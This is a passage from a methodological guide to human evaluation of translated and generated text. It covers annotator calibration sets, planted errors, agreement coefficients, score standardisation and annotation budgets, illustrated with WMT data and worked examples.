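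Drawing 100 unrelated sentences would avoid that problem but cause a worse one, because annotators can't judge many sentences without reading the surrounding ones. Knowles and Lo cite a study of English–Russian subtitles by Voita and colleagues (2019), which found that in 7% of pairs of consecutive sentences, both translations seemed good separately but were wrong together. They also cite an experiment by Castilho (2021), in which annotators agreed more about isolated sentences than about sentences in a document. Castilho suspects this was partly because annotators without context may accept ambiguous translations. A calibration set of isolated sentences could therefore make annotators look more consistent than they will be in a study of whole documents.

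Short passages from many documents are a reasonable compromise. WMT's English–German set has 93 segments from only nine documents. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which tested a new annotation method with professional translators, used 97 segments from 38 documents.

The choice of systems matters as much. Random selection may miss the best and worst texts, and selecting whole passages makes this more likely. If one system in ten is terrible, a hundred segments drawn separately have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including none of its output (0.9¹⁰⁰), while ten passages of ten segments have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

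The WMT calibration sets had such a gap because they contained none of the deliberately damaged translations that the organisers had planted elsewhere in the evaluation to catch careless annotators. Most annotators scored those translations close to 0, so without them the calibration sets gave no information about how people used the bottom of the scale. Knowles and Lo suggest choosing the items by hand, with human translations and both strong and weak systems, perhaps using automatic scores to estimate quality in advance. The set also needs mediocre texts. If every text is excellent or dreadful, annotators will give only very high and very low scores, and nobody will learn how they treat texts in between. A set of twenty passages, each five segments long, might contain four human translations, four by weak systems and twelve by systems of middling to good quality.

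A calibration set has more extreme texts than the main study, which matters if an annotator is lenient only towards bad writing. It is safest to record the expected quality of each text and compare annotators within each quality level as well as overall.

The calibration set should include human-written text because it shows whether annotators recognise good work that departs from the wording of the source. Random selection put one human translation into WMT's English–Czech set, alongside a machine translation of the same passage. Annotators shouldn't know which texts are human-written.

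Planted errors are useful because the organisers know the right answer, which they don't for anything else in the set. If two annotators both miss a wrong date, they will agree with each other, and only someone who planted the date will notice the mistake. WMT made its damaged translations by replacing a run of words with an equally long run from an unrelated translation. That catches annotators who aren't reading, but professional linguists need subtler tests. In the museum notice, an organiser could change "30 June" to "13 June" to test attention to content, or "remain" to "remains" to test attention to grammar.

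Planted errors can also affect the scores of the sentences around them. Knowles and Lo compared the scores that annotators gave the same undamaged segments in the original document and in a version where other segments were damaged. In the damaged version, segments after the damage scored 1.9 points lower on average, while those before it scored about a quarter of a point higher. The effect is small, and it was absent for English–Japanese and in the 2021 crowdworker data. Still, it is easy to avoid by putting planted errors in separate passages and excluding them when comparing annotators' leniency.

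### What the WMT sets cost

The figures below exclude annotators who completed only the calibration set. The last column shows the set's share of the total work for an annotator who did the median amount of other work.

| Language pair | Annotators | Documents in set | Systems in set | Median number of other segments | Calibration share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 16 | 8 | 6 | 900 | 10% |
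| English–German | 14 | 9 | 6 | 1,200 | 8% |
| English–Croatian | 13 | 13 | 7 | 1,200 | 8% |
| English–Japanese | 17 | 9 | 7 | 800 | 11% |
| English–Chinese | 8 | 14 | 8 | 3,600 | 3% |
| Chinese–English | 12 | 15 | 12 | 1,400 | 7% |

The 100 calibration segments add 25% to the cost of an annotator who goes on to judge 400 segments, but only 2.8% for one who judges 3,600. A calibration set is therefore proportionally cheaper for a small, stable team than for a large group of occasional annotators. English–Czech had another ten people who completed the set and then judged nothing else, so 1,000 judgements were spent measuring annotators whose scores nobody needed to adjust. It would be better to have annotators commit to a minimum amount of work before they start the calibration set.

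The time needed to rate a calibration set depends on the method. ESA typically takes 34 seconds per segment, so 100 segments take just under an hour. The professionals in the English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues spent more than six minutes per translation. At that pace, 100 segments would take over ten hours, and a smaller set would make more sense.

Another option is to have every annotator judge some of the study's own items, so that the scores also count as results. *Evaluating Communicative Success* did this with about 35% of its items for each language. This saves less work than it appears to. With 560 items and three annotators, each person judges the 196 shared items and about 121 of their own, so shared items make up 62% of each person's work.

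It is unclear whether WMT kept its calibration sets after 2022. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) still cites the 2022 campaign as its example of annotator calibration. More recent work relies on other safeguards. Kocmi and colleagues gave every annotator an interactive tutorial and ran the ESA evaluation twice with different people. WMT's 2025 data include two sets of ESA annotations for each translation. *Contrastive ESA*, which describes the method WMT adopted in 2026, also ran each evaluation twice.

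Double annotation shows how often two people disagree, but it doesn't necessarily show who is stricter across the whole group. If Anna and Ben judge one set of texts and Clara and David judge another, nobody can tell whether Anna is stricter than Clara. With a calibration set, all four judge the same texts, so their ratings can be compared directly.

### When to use the set, and when to repeat it

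Annotators should do the calibration set after training and before the main work. The English teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use their scale, so it makes sense to begin with about twenty warm-up items whose scores don't count. Doing the set early may also help because annotators tend to adjust their use of the scale to the quality of what they see, and a common set gives them all the same first impression. Knowles and Lo suggest this but had no data to test it.

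Scores can also drift as annotators get tired, grow used to a system's faults or become more skilled. Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's calibration scores with their other scores and found that most annotators used the scale similarly in both. But they compared charts of the scores by eye and pooled all the non-calibration scores, which could hide a gradual change. They also leave open whether annotators shift their standards when the quality of the texts changes. For example, someone who has spent a week rating a terrible system may start to rate mediocre translations more highly.

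A long study should therefore repeat part of the set, perhaps after every 1,000 segments, and again after a long break or when a much better or worse system joins the comparison. The repeated items should appear unannounced among ordinary ones, because annotators who recognise a text may try to remember their old score. New items would avoid this problem, but they can only show that one annotator has drifted from the others, while repeated items can also show that the whole team has become more lenient.

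Detecting drift in an annotator's scoring takes more than a handful of repeated texts. If the difference between an annotator's two scores for the same text has a standard deviation of 12 points, the average difference over 25 texts has a standard error of 2.4 points, so only a drift of about 5 points or more would be distinguishable from noise.

### Training rounds in recent studies

Annotators can be trained entirely through written materials. Knowles and Lo borrow three quick methods from Clark and colleagues (2021): instructions, examples with scores, and pairs of texts with an explanation of why one deserves a higher score. The same instructions can be used for every language, but each language needs new examples and pairs.

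In a calibration round, annotators also discuss their judgments. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), five native speakers of Norwegian compared pairs of generated answers for fluency. They first read detailed guidelines, judged ten examples and discussed their disagreements in a seminar. Then each judged 300 pairs, which took 15 to 20 hours. Leaving out ties, the annotators matched the group's consensus 83.2% of the time. If the consensus included each person's own vote, that figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because five people choosing at random would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

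Ten examples may have been too few. Under the guidelines, even small improvements in fluency should influence an annotator's decision, but minor differences with no clear winner counted as a tie. Annotators could easily disagree about which differences were large enough to matter, and they had to decide this often, since they judged a third of the comparisons between the two best models to be equal. Ten pairs would probably include only one or two such close cases.

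*InstructLR* (Keita, Diarra and colleagues, 2025) used a longer round. Its five annotators corrected text that a language model had written in Zarma, a West African language with over six million speakers. After a 40-minute training session, each annotator judged the same 50 drafts, and the group met to resolve disagreements. Rarer problems are more likely to come up in 50 items than in ten. A problem that affects one item in twenty has a 40% chance of appearing among ten items and a 92% chance among 50.

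All five Zarma annotators later judged a random sample of 351 drafts, and their agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.793. Keita and colleagues don't report whether the sample included any of the 50 training drafts. If both sets were drawn at random from the 7,098 drafts that the automatic filter had flagged or corrected, the expected overlap would be two or three drafts, too few to affect the alpha much.

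Meetings become impractical when a study covers dozens of languages. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) used annotators from outside agencies to collect about 81,000 ratings of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. They trained one or two expert annotators for each language, who gave the other annotators feedback and supplied example ratings for some items. A screening test removed unreliable annotators before they started.

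MENLO also reports agreement before and after changes to its rating process. In a pilot covering five languages, 75% of pairs of ratings for the same answer were within one point of each other on a scale of 1 to 5. The team then revised the prompts and guidelines and built a new annotation tool, and in the full study the figure was 80%. The improvement is modest, though both figures are well above the 52% expected from random ratings. For one quality, whether an answer's tone suited the local culture, agreement in the five pilot languages rose from 75% to 84%, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Because the team changed so much at once, we can't tell how much the training contributed. We can't tell from the Norwegian and Zarma studies either, since neither had a group that skipped the discussion.

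None of the Norwegian or Zarma annotators was a linguist. The Norwegians were master's students in language technology or computer science, and the Zarma group were graduate students with a computer science background and no formal experience of linguistic annotation. Whitehouse and colleagues looked for native speakers from the right region, so their "experts" were not necessarily linguists. Professional linguists probably need less help finding errors, but they still need to discuss how much each error matters. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the professionals' average penalties differed widely even though they had received the same training.

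Licht and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare scores across languages, which is harder. According to Knowles and Lo, they wrote a rubric with examples for judging whether a sentence and its translation have the same meaning, and used calibration sets to make the scores comparable. Suppose translations into Finnish average 75 and translations into Swahili average 60. Either the Swahili system is worse or the Swahili annotators are stricter. To find out which, both groups have to rate the same items in a language they share, even though their main work is in others. WMT compares systems only within a language pair, so its calibration sets didn't need to make scores comparable across languages.

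### Disagreements that training should leave alone

Discussion can also remove differences that the study should record. Some of the disagreements among the Zarma annotators came from regional vocabulary and sentence structure. Keita and colleagues settled every disagreement by majority vote or, if there was no majority, let the lead author decide. This is sensible for a spelling mistake, but if one of five annotators comes from a different region, the other four will outvote that person every time, and the final data will treat a normal regional expression as an error. Knowles and Lo warn of the same danger when organisers use a calibration set to drop annotators who disagree with the rest.

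Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, deliberately kept their annotators' disagreements. At least three annotators independently judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.516, but at least some of the disagreement carried information, because in preliminary experiments models trained on the full range of answers did better than models trained only on the majority answer, especially on the tweets that had divided annotators most.

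This evidence applies only partly to generated text. The tweets were written by people, and working out what someone left unsaid takes more interpretation than checking a verb ending or whether "30 June" matches the source. The argument applies best to fluency, where two competent linguists can reasonably differ over whether a phrase is stiff or merely formal.

Pastor and Oostdijk distinguish between inconsistency, which comes from the difficulty of the task, and genuine differences in how people interpret a text. This distinction is useful in a training meeting. If an annotator overlooked an error, a reminder is enough. If two people read a rule differently, the organisers should rewrite it. If both understood the rule and the text and still disagree, they should keep their own scores, and the organisers should note the reason. Otherwise the group may adopt the opinion of its most confident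 member, which would raise agreement without improving the judgements.

Whoever commissions the study needs to settle disagreements about dialect. If the product is for readers in one region, the guidelines should name that region's dialect and the annotators should come from there. If it is for several regions, the team needs annotators from each, and the organisers should compare the groups' scores before averaging them.

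## Reading the calibration results and adjusting scores

When the annotators have finished the calibration set, the organisers have a table of scores with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. Annotators may disagree because one of them is strict with every text, has misread a rule, or is careless. No single agreement figure can distinguish these causes, and the common figures differ because they measure different things.

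### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators gave the same answer:

A = (texts with the same answer) / (all texts)

Suppose two linguists mark 100 texts as faulty or clean. They both call 20 texts faulty and both call 50 clean, so their raw agreement is 70%. This figure is easy to understand, but it overstates how consistently they judge the texts, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who choose at random between two labels will agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time.

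Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement we would expect if both annotators called texts faulty as often as they do now but ignored what the texts said. The figures in this example come from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008). One linguist calls 30 of 100 texts faulty and the other calls 40 faulty. By chance they would both say "faulty" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the texts and both say "clean" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. E is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. The linguists achieved about a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

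Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, basic kappa treats scores of 84 and 85 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 20 and 85. Alpha can use the squared difference instead, so a one-point difference has little effect.

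Alpha also estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own habits and so penalizes differences in those habits less. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled measures such as alpha when a small shared set stands in for a large job with one annotator per item, because differences in habits do real damage in such a job. By their derivation, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not equal for two annotators and simple labels, although James (2026) equates them in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures. In the example above, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348.

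Rank correlation compares how two annotators order the texts, regardless of the exact scores they gave. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones.

The four measures can give very different results for the same scores. Suppose Anna gives five texts 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and Ben gives the same texts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100.

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
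|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | How often do they give the same score? |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | Do they match more often than their habits would produce by chance? |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.40 | Are two scores for one text closer than two scores picked from anywhere? |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 | Do they put the texts in the same order? |

If the organisers subtract 20 points from each of Ben's scores, all four measures show perfect agreement. A low alpha with a high rank correlation is therefore typical of annotators who differ mainly in leniency, which is the easiest problem to correct.

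### Where the 0.667 threshold comes from

The 0.667 minimum is part of a rule under which an alpha or kappa above 0.8 counts as good. The rule comes from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, a field in which researchers label documents by hand and then look for correlations between the labels. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the rule to a remark that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Carletta had introduced the rule to computational linguistics in 1996. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff's description of the lower boundary was "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 he considered even 0.8 a low standard. Landis and Koch, in another well-known scale published in 1977, call everything between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", so a kappa of 0.65 is substantial on their scale but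 too low to use under Krippendorff's rule.

Evaluations of generated text rarely reach the threshold. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, surveyed 135 papers from ten years of text generation conferences. Only 24 reported agreement, with averages of 0.62 for alpha and 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, so applying the threshold strictly would mean discarding most of the evaluations.

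Amidei and colleagues argue that competent readers can differ about fluency or clarity and still judge consistently. They cite 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Kappa was only 0.52, but the correlation between the experts' scores was 0.98. Where the experts disagreed, the third was systematically more generous than the second, and the second more generous than the first.

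That correlation somewhat overstates how well the annotators agree. The researchers used a coefficient called gamma, which leaves out every pair of texts that either annotator scored equally, and a four-point scale produces many ties. The argument also depends on how the study assigns texts to experts. If all three experts score every text, their differences in strictness affect every system alike. But if only one expert scores each text, a system can do badly just because its texts went to the strictest expert. A high correlation shows that the scores are worth adjusting, but they may not be ready to use without adjustment.

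The same researchers had tried to eliminate disagreement by improving their guidelines. In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018), four people judged questions about short passages over several rounds, and some disagreement remained after every revision of the guidelines. Two of the four were authors of the paper and the other two had never studied linguistics, so the experiment can't show how much disagreement would remain among professionals. But the paper also cites a study by Sampson and Babarczy in which two experts analysed English grammar with a 449-page manual and still disagreed. Sampson and Babarczy concluded that the main obstacle was applying clear rules consistently, more than writing them.

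Reidsma and Carletta make a different objection to the threshold, that the pattern of disagreement can matter more than the amount. They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, added errors like those of human annotators, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the resulting examples. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even from data with a low kappa. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its accuracy looked better than it was because the test data had the same fault. When the true pattern was weak, this happened even with kappa above 0.8.

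Their experiment concerned training data, but the same reasoning applies to comparing systems. Suppose one annotator's scores differ from the group's by 20 points in either direction, at random. Over 1,000 texts, that annotator's average will typically be off by only 0.6 points. Suppose another annotator takes 5 points off every text by one system because they dislike its formal style. That system's average will still be 5 points too low after 1,000 texts, even though the second annotator's alpha may be much better than the first's.

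Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality. They still doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, and they ask researchers to publish the full table of who chose which label. For a calibration set, 0.667 works best as a signal to look at the individual disagreements. A team that gets 0.6 because one person is lenient has a much smaller problem than a team that gets 0.7 while half its members misread the rule about omissions.

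### When errors are rare

Good systems make few serious errors, so agreement coefficients can be low even when linguists rarely disagree. Suppose two linguists check 100 texts for mistranslations. They agree that 94 are clean, and each flags three texts that the other passed. The coefficient would be much higher in a study where they also disagreed about six of 100 texts, but half the texts contained errors.

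| | Errors rare | Errors in half the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say clean | 94 | 47 |
| Both say faulty | 0 | 47 |
| Only one says faulty | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 94.18% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.03 | 0.88 |

In the study with rare errors, each linguist calls 97% of the texts clean. By chance alone, they would both call 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of the texts clean and 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% faulty, for a total agreement of 94.18%. Their actual agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly negative.

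Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure, though many researchers call this a paradox. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, annotators can agree on nearly everything without being able to do so. They show that for rare errors, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's flags that the other also raised, which here is zero out of three.

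Replacing one of the linguists with someone who passes every text without reading it would raise raw agreement from 94% to 97%, but kappa would be exactly 0. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses a program to search social media for complaints about AI, two annotators checked samples of the program's output. Nearly all of it was correct, and kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one annotator had given the same answer every time.

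The researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks when one label dominates, and concluded from it that reliability was strong. But AC1 can be high even when raters disagree about which texts are faulty. It is 0.94 for the two linguists who never flagged the same text. That value is a fair description if the researchers only need the share of clean texts, which both linguists put at about 97%, but misleading if they need to know which texts are faulty.

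Kappa is also very unstable with so few errors. If the linguists had flagged one text in common, it would be 0.31, and with two in common, 0.66. Because one text can move the result from worthless to nearly acceptable, the coefficient needs a confidence interval, which James recommends in any case. Agreement on the flagged texts alone is also worth reporting. To calculate it, the organisers double the number of texts that both linguists flagged and divide by the total number of flags. The result is 0% when errors are rare and 94% when they are common. Raw agreement is still useful beside the coefficients. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, reports all three because a low coefficient may come from inconsistent judging or from one dominant label.

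A better calibration set prevents much of the problem. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. That takes about 5,600 texts (5 / 0.03²) if 3% contain an error, but only 80 if a quarter do. This is another reason to plant errors and include output from weak systems, though the resulting kappa describes the calibration set and will be higher than the same annotators would get on ordinary texts.

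### The Luxembourgish ratings

*LuxIT* (Valline, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write instructions and answers in Luxembourgish as training material for other models. Three native speakers, with backgrounds in computer science and history, rated 100 of these pairs from 1 to 3 on four qualities. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for three or more raters. It then took the majority score for each quality and discarded every pair that scored 1 on any of them, which left 69 pairs.

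| | Fleiss' kappa | "Excellent" among the 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 0.243 | 33.3% |
| Factual accuracy | −0.019 | 94.2% |
| Following the instruction | 0.102 | 92.8% |
| Helpfulness | 0.090 | 79.7% |

The factual accuracy result resembles the example with rare errors. Nearly every answer got the top score, so kappa depended on a handful of lower scores, which the annotators gave to different answers. The low kappa doesn't show that the answers were inaccurate, but the 94.2% is weak evidence that they were accurate, because majority voting can produce such a figure from ratings unrelated to the texts. If three people each called 85% of answers excellent at random, the majority verdict would be "excellent" for 94% of the answers.

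The rubric made the task harder because it defined the top score as complete accuracy "according to the source text", but the annotators didn't have the article on which the model had based its answer. They could only judge whether the answer seemed right. Valline and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible falsehood could have passed, and that the score doesn't measure faithfulness.

A third of the 69 pairs were excellent in linguistic quality and the rest were acceptable, so the low agreement can't be explained by one score being rare. The rubric reserved a 3 for "grammatically perfect" Luxembourgish and gave a 2 for minor errors, a slightly robotic tone or too many loan words. Annotators had to decide whether one stiff phrase or French borrowing was enough to lose the point, and when they decided differently, their scores differed by a full point on a three-point scale. The study recommends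 more detailed rubrics and calibration sessions, which seems right, but it doesn't show how professional linguists would have done on the same task.

### How WMT's annotators used the scale

Annotators who scored the same texts in the 2022 WMT calibration sets used the scale from 0 to 100 differently. Knowles and Lo describe one English–Japanese annotator who never gave a score below 52, though most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another put 53 of 100 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. A third gave every segment a score between 83 and 87, while many others used more than 40 different scores for the same material.

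Annotators who used only a few scores stayed near the slider's seven marks (0, 16.7, 33.3 and so on) or halfway between them. In earlier years the slider had marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and scores clustered there instead. Nobody had told the annotators whether to use the whole scale, so it was reasonable either to treat it as a seven-point scale or to use it continuously.

Knowles and Lo also calculated the rank correlation for every pair of annotators.

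| Language pair | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| English–Croatian | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Chinese–English | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| English–Japanese | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| English–German | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| English–Chinese | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

These figures are low, and leniency can't explain them, because it doesn't affect rank correlation. Part of the reason may be that the segments were too similar in quality. When most translations are good, small differences of opinion are enough to change their order. Markle and colleagues' students, who saw everything from nonsense to flawless sentences, had much higher correlations. Scores that cluster on a few points also create ties, which lose information about order. In English–Japanese, the pairs of annotators with the lowest correlations included people who clustered their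 scores or never went below 50.

Annotators weren't always consistent with themselves either. Some of the sets included a few segments twice. Most people's two scores for the same segment typically differed by 5 points or less, but for some the typical difference was as much as 29. With only five to seven repeats each, these figures are rough estimates.

As far as Knowles and Lo could tell, habits such as clustering scores or avoiding the bottom of the scale mostly continued after the calibration set. Annotators who did a lot of work also tended to have a calibration average close to their overall average. Their averages on individual batches varied much more, and the data can't show whether their standards had shifted or the batches differed in quality. The evidence supports using the calibration set to identify an annotator who never scores below 50, but it gives weaker support for using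 it to correct a 3-point difference in leniency months later.

### Standardising scores

The usual correction for leniency is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is a score, μ is the annotator's average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that annotator's scores spread. A z-score of 0 is average for that annotator, and −1 is one standard deviation below average. The method removes differences between annotators in level and spread, so a 64 from a generous annotator can count the same as a 50 from a strict one.

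The result depends on which scores are averaged. WMT has sometimes averaged each batch of 100 or 200 segments separately, which is risky when batches differ in quality. Suppose Clara and David are equally strict, and both average 70 on the calibration set with a standard deviation of 15. Clara then happens to get a batch of poor translations, while David gets a batch of good ones. The standard deviation within each batch is also 15.

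| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the batch | 50 | 80 |
| Its z-score, standardised within the batch | 0 | 0 |
| Its z-score, standardised on the calibration set | −1.33 | +0.67 |

Standardising within the batch subtracts 50 from Clara's scores and 80 from David's, so a typical translation in either batch scores as average. This removes the 30-point difference in quality, because the method treats the low quality of Clara's translations as strict scoring. On the calibration set, Clara and David scored the same texts and both averaged 70, so the organisers subtract 70 from both annotators' scores and the 30-point difference remains.

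If Anna, a lenient annotator, averages 80 on the calibration set with a standard deviation of 12, her score of 64 has a z-score of (64 − 80) / 12 = −1.33, the same as Clara's 50. To report results on a familiar scale, the organisers can multiply each z-score by 15 and add 70, which turns Anna's 64 into a 50 and leaves Clara's scores unchanged.

Uneven batches became more likely when WMT began to show sentences in context, because annotators now judge blocks of about ten segments by one system, and a batch of 100 may contain nothing from some systems. Knowles and Lo found that standardising by batch changed the order of a single annotator's judgements, since the same raw score could end up higher in a batch of poor translations than in a batch of good ones. The rank correlation between an annotator's raw and standardised scores, which would be 1 if the order were unchanged, was mostly above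 0.9 but fell to 0.76 in the worst case.

Another option is to standardise each annotator's scores using the average and spread of all their work. This preserves the order in which each person ranked the segments, and it works well for someone who has judged thousands of segments from every system. For someone with one or two batches, it is hardly better than standardising by batch. Using the calibration set means that everyone is standardised on the same segments, but the average and spread are then estimated from about 100 segments. If annotators score language and content separately, each score needs its own correction, because a linguist can be strict about grammar and generous about meaning.

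### What standardising cannot repair

A z-score shifts and rescales an annotator's scores but keeps the shape of their distribution. Suppose one annotator gives half the texts 40 and the rest 80, while another spreads scores evenly around 60. If both have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, standardising adjusts both sets of scores in the same way. The second annotator still has many scores near the middle, and the first still has none. Knowles and Lo mention the median and the interquartile range as alternatives to the average and standard deviation. These are less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but they don't change the shape either.

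Standardising can also turn tiny differences into large ones. The annotator whose scores all lay between 83 and 87 had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. After standardising, a one-point difference in this annotator's scores becomes about 1.3 standard deviations, equivalent to about 19 points from a colleague with a standard deviation of 15. On some screens one point on the slider is only about six pixels wide, so a slight slip of the mouse would substantially change a translation's standardised score.

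Shifting and rescaling scores also cannot resolve a disagreement about order. If Anna prefers version A of a text and Ben prefers version B, they will still disagree after the adjustment. Standardising on the calibration set would leave the median rank correlation of 0.14 for English–Chinese unchanged. Adjustment is therefore most useful for teams whose members already agree on which texts are better, and a team with correlations near zero needs a different remedy.

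### Choosing a remedy

In a later handbook chapter, Artstein warns that an overall coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between items, and suggests using agreement studies to explore the data instead of just accepting or rejecting a scheme. For a calibration set, that means comparing each annotator with the rest, recalculating alpha without each person in turn, and reading the texts with the widest spread of scores.

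| Sign in the calibration results | Action |
|---|---|
| Annotators rank the texts alike but differ in level or spread | Adjust the scores |
| One person departs from the others on one quality or one type of error | Retrain that person |
| Many people disagree about the same type of text or label | Reword the rubric |
| After retraining, one person's scores are unrelated to anyone's, and the person misses planted errors or contradicts earlier answers | Drop the annotator |

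To tell a faulty rubric from ordinary carelessness, Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagreed. If the disagreements are random, knowing one person's labels should not help predict the other's. If one linguist writes "terminology" almost every time the other writes "mistranslation", they are applying different rules, and the rubric probably permits both. Clustered scores are also a reason to improve the instructions. Organisers can tell annotators to use the whole scale, or give everyone a seven-point scale with a description of each point. They can also round everyone's scores to seven points afterwards, but this loses detail and doesn't remove the differences in how each annotator's scores are distributed.

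Retraining makes sense when the problem is confined to one part of the task. Amidei and colleagues examined six people's ratings of automatically generated questions on five qualities. Two of the six gave ratings for variety that correlated poorly with those of a third annotator, who agreed closely with two others. The researchers suspected that these two had misunderstood what "variety" meant. Such annotators may still be reliable on grammar, so excluding them altogether would lose good data. After retraining, they should score new texts to show that it worked.

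Dropping an annotator requires the most evidence, partly because chance affects the correlations. With about 95 segments, a true correlation of zero will often come out as −0.1 or +0.1. Low correlations with everyone, together with missed planted errors, are much stronger evidence than a low correlation with one colleague, which means little. Two annotators who agree with each other but not with the group may just speak a different dialect.

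The organisers should fix these rules before they see how the systems rank. Otherwise they will be tempted to find fault with whichever annotator gave low scores to the system they expected to win. If they drop an annotator, they should remove all of that person's scores. If they adjust scores, they should also publish the raw ones so that others can check whether the adjustment changed the result.

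## One annotator per item or several

After calibration, the organisers have to decide whether to spend the rest of their budget on more texts or more ratings per text. Two hundred ratings can cover 200 texts once, 100 texts twice or 20 texts ten times. Many projects use three to five annotators per text by convention. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces this number to general work on machine learning, not to research on evaluation.

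Developers usually want to know which system is better on average, and one annotator per text is generally the best use of money for that purpose. Several annotators per text make sense when texts are hard to get or the developer wants to answer a different question.

### Three sources of uncertainty

A system's average score can be misleading for three reasons. The texts in the study may happen to be easier or harder than usual. Each rating contains some noise, because annotators have lapses of attention and personal reactions to particular texts. The annotators may also be stricter or more lenient as a group than other linguists would be. If N texts get K ratings each, and J annotators share the work equally, the variance of the average score is

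variance = I/N + R/(N × K) + A/J

I is the item variance, or how much the texts differ in quality. R is the residual variance, or the noise in a single rating. A is the annotator variance, or how much annotators differ in leniency. The formula treats the texts and the annotators as random samples.

N × K is the total number of ratings, so the middle term stays the same for a fixed budget. Raising K only lowers N, which makes the first term larger. Suppose linguists score texts from 0 to 10, the item variance is 4, the residual variance is 6, and the budget covers 200 ratings. Without the annotator term, the variances are:

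| Annotators per text | Texts | Item term | Residual term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4/200 = 0.02 | 6/200 = 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 100 | 4/100 = 0.04 | 6/200 = 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 40 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 6/200 = 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 20 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 6/200 = 0.03 | 0.23 |

A study with two annotators per text would need 280 ratings to be as precise as single annotation is with 200.

The annotator term can be larger than the other two together. If annotators' leniency has a standard deviation of one point, A is 1 and a team of five adds 1/5 = 0.2 to the variance. Only a larger team reduces this term. Adding texts doesn't, nor does having the same five people judge every text twice. Standardising scores doesn't help either, because it brings the five annotators to a common level without showing whether that level is right. In a comparison between systems, however, leniency cancels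 out if every annotator judges an equal share of each system's output.

With only one rating per text, nobody can tell how much of the variation in scores comes from the texts and how much from noise. The calibration set makes it possible to estimate the noise, because more than one annotator scores the same texts. For two annotators, the noise variance R is roughly half the average squared difference between their scores, after correcting for any difference in leniency.

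### When texts are expensive or scarce

So far, the only cost of adding a text has been the cost of rating it. But a developer who wants to test summaries of hospital records may first have to pay someone to remove the patients' names from each record. If preparing a text costs c and each rating costs a, the whole study costs N × (c + a × K). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

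(I + R/K) × (c + a × K)

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on K. I × a × K grows with K, and R × c/K shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best K = √((R × c) / (I × a))

Suppose each record costs €12 to prepare and each rating costs €2. With the same variances as before, the best K is √((6 × 12) / (4 × 2)) = 3. A budget of €1,800 then pays for 100 records with three ratings each, and the variance is 0.06. With one rating each, the same budget covers 128 records, but the variance is 0.078. Two or four annotators per record give nearly the same variance as three, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. If preparation costs nothing, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one annotator.

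Time spent reading the source counts towards c only if one person reads it for everyone, for instance by listing the facts in a long report. If every annotator has to read it, the time counts towards a, and a long source is a reason to use fewer annotators per text.

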